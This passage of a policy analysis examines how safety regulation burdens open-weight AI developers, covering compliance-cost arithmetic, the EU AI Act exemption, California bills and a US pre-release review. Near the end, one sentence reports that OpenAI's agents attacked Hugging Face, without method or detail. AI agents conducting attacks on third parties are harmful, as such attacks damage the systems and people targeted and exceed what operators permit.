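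To protect the lead, Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. The controls and limits apply to American suppliers, whom American courts can reach, so they can raise costs even for a developer that ignores every fine. But those costs rise by the same amount whether or not the developer tests its models, so they give it no reason to start testing.

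## Open-weight releases

Publishing a model's weights changes which safety duties its developer can carry out. A court can order a company to stop selling access to a dangerous model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights also usually leaves the developer with little revenue to pay for the duties it can still carry out.

### Duties before and after release

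| Duty | What happens once the weights are public | Who can still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, model report | Nothing changes | Developer |
| Tests before release | About the same work as for a closed model | Developer |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The duty loses its purpose | – |
| Monitoring use | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers | Companies that host the model or build on it |
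| Fixing a flaw | The fix reaches only users who install the new version | Developer and users together |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can stop offering it, but the copies remain | Nobody |
| Controlling modified versions | The developer has only its licence terms | Whoever makes the changes |

Testing needs the same specialists and about the same computing time whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Slater (2026) notes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open systems can include safety tests, documentation and secure development practices.

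The tests may have to be stricter for open-weight models, though. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove a model's safeguards after release. The developer therefore needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. A closed developer can also start with a few customers and fix problems before a wider launch. An open developer can do this only if it first offers the model as a closed service.

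Publishing a model's weights also saves the developer money. It no longer has to guard them against spies or pay to monitor how other people use the model. Monitoring can be one of a closed developer's largest safety costs. If a law still requires monitoring, the companies that host the model pay for it, and nobody monitors people who run the model at home.

### Paying for compliance without sales

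The earlier formula gives an AI developer's cost-to-sales ratio as (F + n × M)/S + v. An open release removes most of v, the part that grows with use, but also most of S.

Suppose two developers each spend $30 million a year on frameworks, tests and reports. (All figures in this example are invented.) One keeps its model weights closed and has $600 million in revenue. It spends another 4% of that on monitoring, so compliance costs it $54 million, or 9% of revenue. The other releases its weights, earns $60 million from hosting and advice, and does no monitoring. Compliance costs it $24 million less, but that $30 million is 50% of its revenue.

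Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* why developers earn little revenue from open-weight models. A developer that opens its model can no longer charge directly for use and has to rely on indirect benefits such as reputation. If the licence allows it, any hosting company can offer the same model without paying the developer, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

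Customers benefit from those low prices. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. That leaves only a tenth of the old spending for everyone who supplies the new models and the computers they run on.

Large companies can publish weights because they earn their money elsewhere. Amazon has released its first open-weight model and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, relaying a CNBC report. An analyst quoted there says open models may increase use of a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them is uncertain. For a chip maker with sales of $100 billion, the $30 million programme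 in the example costs 0.03% of sales. At a 50% profit margin, $60 million of extra chip orders from the free model would cover that cost.

A developer without such a business may withhold a model that is worth far more to users than compliance costs. If compliance costs $10 million and the model earns its developer $4 million, the developer will not release it, even if it would have saved users $200 million. But the developer also would not bear most of the harm the model might do. Low revenue is therefore a better reason for someone else to help pay for the tests than for skipping them.

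### The European exemption

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but only for models without systemic risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) describes the duties that remain. The rule on representatives in the table comes from the Act itself.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
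| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption covers paperwork, which is among the cheaper duties. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold for systemic risk must still meet the expensive duties, whether or not it publishes the weights.

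A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts some commercial uses, so those models probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download them.

The Act also denies the exemption to monetised products, as Qiu and colleagues note. This suits universities and volunteers. A start-up has to produce the extra documents as soon as it begins to charge for its model, although by then it has some revenue to pay for them.

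### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs that developers were responding to the Act. They collected public records from Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. They searched these records for four phrases, including "AI Act" and the law's official number. Two people then read and sorted the matches, removing those unrelated to the law.

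Of more than 4.2 million repository cards (pages that describe a model, dataset or application), 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned it, 955 (94%) contained statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners claimed to comply, and others said European users were responsible for following the law. Few explained how they complied.

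Nine model cards included claims that the Act did not apply. One owner argued that the Act covers only models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, ten of which were started by one person.

Developers may have several reasons for not mentioning the law. Many models on the site are too narrow for the duties on general-purpose models to apply. Other developers may rely on the exemption, handle legal matters elsewhere or not know about the law. A search for the law's name also misses developers who write every required document without naming it. The study is therefore good evidence that few developers advertise compliance, but it does not measure how many comply or what they spend.

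Developers who rely on the exemption may often be mistaken. A model qualifies only if it has a licence that permits free use, and an earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. Developers therefore still have to do some paperwork to qualify for the exemption.

The study found one sign of withdrawal. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image models, wrote that they had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. They were also simplifying their range, so they might have retired the models anyway.

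### Whether an exemption makes developers publish

Exempting open models from a duty has much the same effect on a developer's choice as fining closed ones. Qiu and colleagues analyse that choice as a game. A regulator decides how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to escape a penalty. A developer then chooses how open to make its model, and a second company, the specialist, pays to adapt it for a particular use. In simplified form, the developer keeps its model closed if:

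penalty < required openness × (revenue given up + release costs − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

Suppose that full openness would cost a developer $60 million in revenue and $20 million in release work, but would earn it $10 million in reputation and save $5 million in hosting. The net cost is $65 million. If the required openness is 0.8, compliance costs 0.8 times that, or $52 million, and the developer will keep the model closed if the penalty is any lower. A $30 million penalty would therefore cost the developer money without making the model more open. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

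The outcome also depends on how good the model is. A developer with a weak model earns little from keeping it closed, and some rules then benefit both companies because the specialist improves the model. If the model is already strong, a rule that opens it mainly moves money from the developer to the specialist.

On this reasoning, the European exemption is unlikely to change what leading developers do. The documentation it saves them is worth very little compared with the revenue from a leading closed model. The exemption matters more to developers who would release their weights anyway, since it lowers their costs. Qiu and colleagues tested their model only against the broad pattern that closed models have been ahead of open ones, not against firms' actual spending. They also assume that more openness is generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety as well.

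### Duties on companies that modify a model

A company that modifies a model rarely becomes its provider under the Commission's test, which sets the threshold at one-third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek's V3, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1.9 million at the price DeepSeek reported. Most companies that adapt a model spend far less. Those that exceed the threshold with an ordinary model only have to document their own changes.

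If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. At the same price, the lower amount of compute costs about $56,000. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore bring many more of its users under the law.

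The test can also miss large changes that happen in steps. If five companies modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original computing power, the final version has taken twice as much computing power as the original, but none of the five has become a provider.

Moving duties to the companies that adapt a model can reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze a game in which a developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's model share the revenue from a product. They find that a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than no rule would.

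A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each point of safety raises the product's revenue by $20,000, which the two companies split equally. Adding n points of safety costs a company $1,000 × n². The developer decides how much safety to add before the other company does.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
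| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Finished product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Developer must add 6 and finished product must reach 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | $84,000 | $84,000 |

Without a rule, a developer that added nothing would end up with a product at 5 points, because the specialist would still add only 5. The minimum of 8 removes that risk, so the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the work to the specialist. A stricter rule that covers both companies makes each better off, because each benefits from the other's required spending.

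The result depends on customers paying for safety and on the two companies sharing the revenue. A developer that publishes its weights and takes no share of the revenue has no such financial reason to add safety. In the example, it would add none under any rule that did not cover it. The specialist, which now keeps all the revenue, would choose 10 points without being required to, so the weak rule would change nothing. The danger is greater where the developer earns money from what others build, for example by hosting it.

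Placing duties on users also makes each of them pay the same fixed costs. If 400 companies each spend $50,000 on the same general tests of one open model, they spend $20 million on work that the developer could have done once for perhaps $2 million. Under REACH, chemical firms avoid this duplication by sharing test data. Some tests still belong with the user, because a model that is harmless in a translation tool may be dangerous with access to a power station's controls.

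### Two Californian bills

Slater argues that a duty should match what a company knows and controls. Open-source developers persuaded California's legislature to apply that principle in a law on children's ages. The law, enacted in 2025, requires makers of operating systems to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, often have no accounts to attach an age to.

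In August 2026 California's legislature passed AB 1856, which exempts from the state's age-verification law anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The Senate vote was 39 to 0, according to Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*. The exemption does not cover AI models, but lawmakers could reuse its wording.

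The second dispute concerns California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in what their systems produce. According to a California Assembly analysis, a provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to add the label, and must revoke the licence of anyone it knows has removed that ability.

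A closed developer can cut off a customer's access in minutes, but open-source licences are normally permanent and irrevocable so that people can safely build on the software. The code-sharing platform GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked the legislature to change the revocation rule in SB 1000, a bill to rewrite the Act. They argued that the law already covers people who modify and deploy a system, and that notifying users of good practice, as a European code does, would be enough.

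Open-source developers had not clearly won this dispute by the end of the summer. SB 1000 was still pending when TechInformed described it in August. The Build, a personal blog, reports that the August draft still contained a revocation clause, though a less alarming one than critics had suggested. Fines under the existing Act are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a year-long violation could cost about $1.8 million. SB 1000 would remove the threshold that limits the Act to large providers.

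The Build predicts that small developers will bear part of the burden of the bill's duties on platforms that host models. A platform that could be fined for hosting a non-compliant model may use automatic filters, block Californian users or accept weights only from developers who vouch for them in a signed statement, since it is unlikely to examine every upload. A large company can easily supply such a statement, but a student sharing a small model may not bother.

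### The American review of new models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials explained the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August.

Companies were told that the US reviews would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people familiar with the decision cited in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) also reported the exemption. No official text confirmed it at the time, and the White House had still not published the framework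 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption saves open developers little because the programme is voluntary and closed developers can decline a review too. But a closed developer that takes part and waits 30 days may lose sales to an open competitor that releases at once. The gap between them would be much larger if Congress made reviews compulsory and kept the exemption. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

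### The dispute over equal rules

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights. *Победа открытых весов*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the total at more than 270 and lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories. The letter warned that restrictions would weaken competition and push development out of the United States without guaranteeing safety. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out the computing power.

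Part of their argument is about China. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he wants the United States to develop safer ones so that it does not cede the field. UA.News cites one tracker's count of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In the latest week as of 3 December 2026, models from Chinese laboratories produced 73% of that text and models from American laboratories produced 19%. American models lead on broader measures, accounting for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.

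Regulation can explain little of the Chinese lead in open models so far, because that lead grew while American rules imposed almost no costs on open releases. Price is a more likely cause, as in Revolut's case. A costly new rule could still widen the lead, especially if only American developers obeyed it.

However, a release cannot be undone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Guillaume Princen, an executive at Anthropic, which sells closed models, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the open-source Linux Foundation, replied that closed models have flaws too, and that people can fix the flaws they can see. This is a good answer for a bank that wants a secure system, but it does not help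 against someone who prefers the flawed version and keeps it.

Developers can justify spending more on tests before an open release because they can't withdraw the model afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm a month, and that the developer would discover the flaw after two months. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the expected harm is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. If the weights are public and people use the model for two years, the expected harm is 5% of $240 million, or $12 million. A test that would reliably find the flaw is therefore worth twelve times as much before an open release.

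Supporters of open weights object that this counts harm that would happen anyway. According to Kommersant, Princeton researchers argue that the risk of an open model should be compared with that of existing alternatives, and that the extra risk is usually small. If 90% of the misuse would have happened with another model, the expected extra harm in the example falls from $12 million to $1.2 million, close to the figure for a closed model. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to an executive quoted by Cybernews.

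An open model that matches others already in circulation adds little risk, but the first to reach a dangerous ability adds more because no other open model offers it. Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and a lag of that length would put open models at the same level between August and November. Kommersant cites a US agency's 2024 finding that open weights were not risky enough to justify restrictions, but that finding concerned much weaker models.

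The burden on open developers also depends on what "equal rules" require. If every developer must run the same tests before release, large companies that publish weights can afford them, and small developers could comply if the law exempted models well behind the frontier or if public money paid for the tests. But no open developer can comply at any price with a rule that requires it to monitor, recall and control its models, so such a rule would ban open releases.
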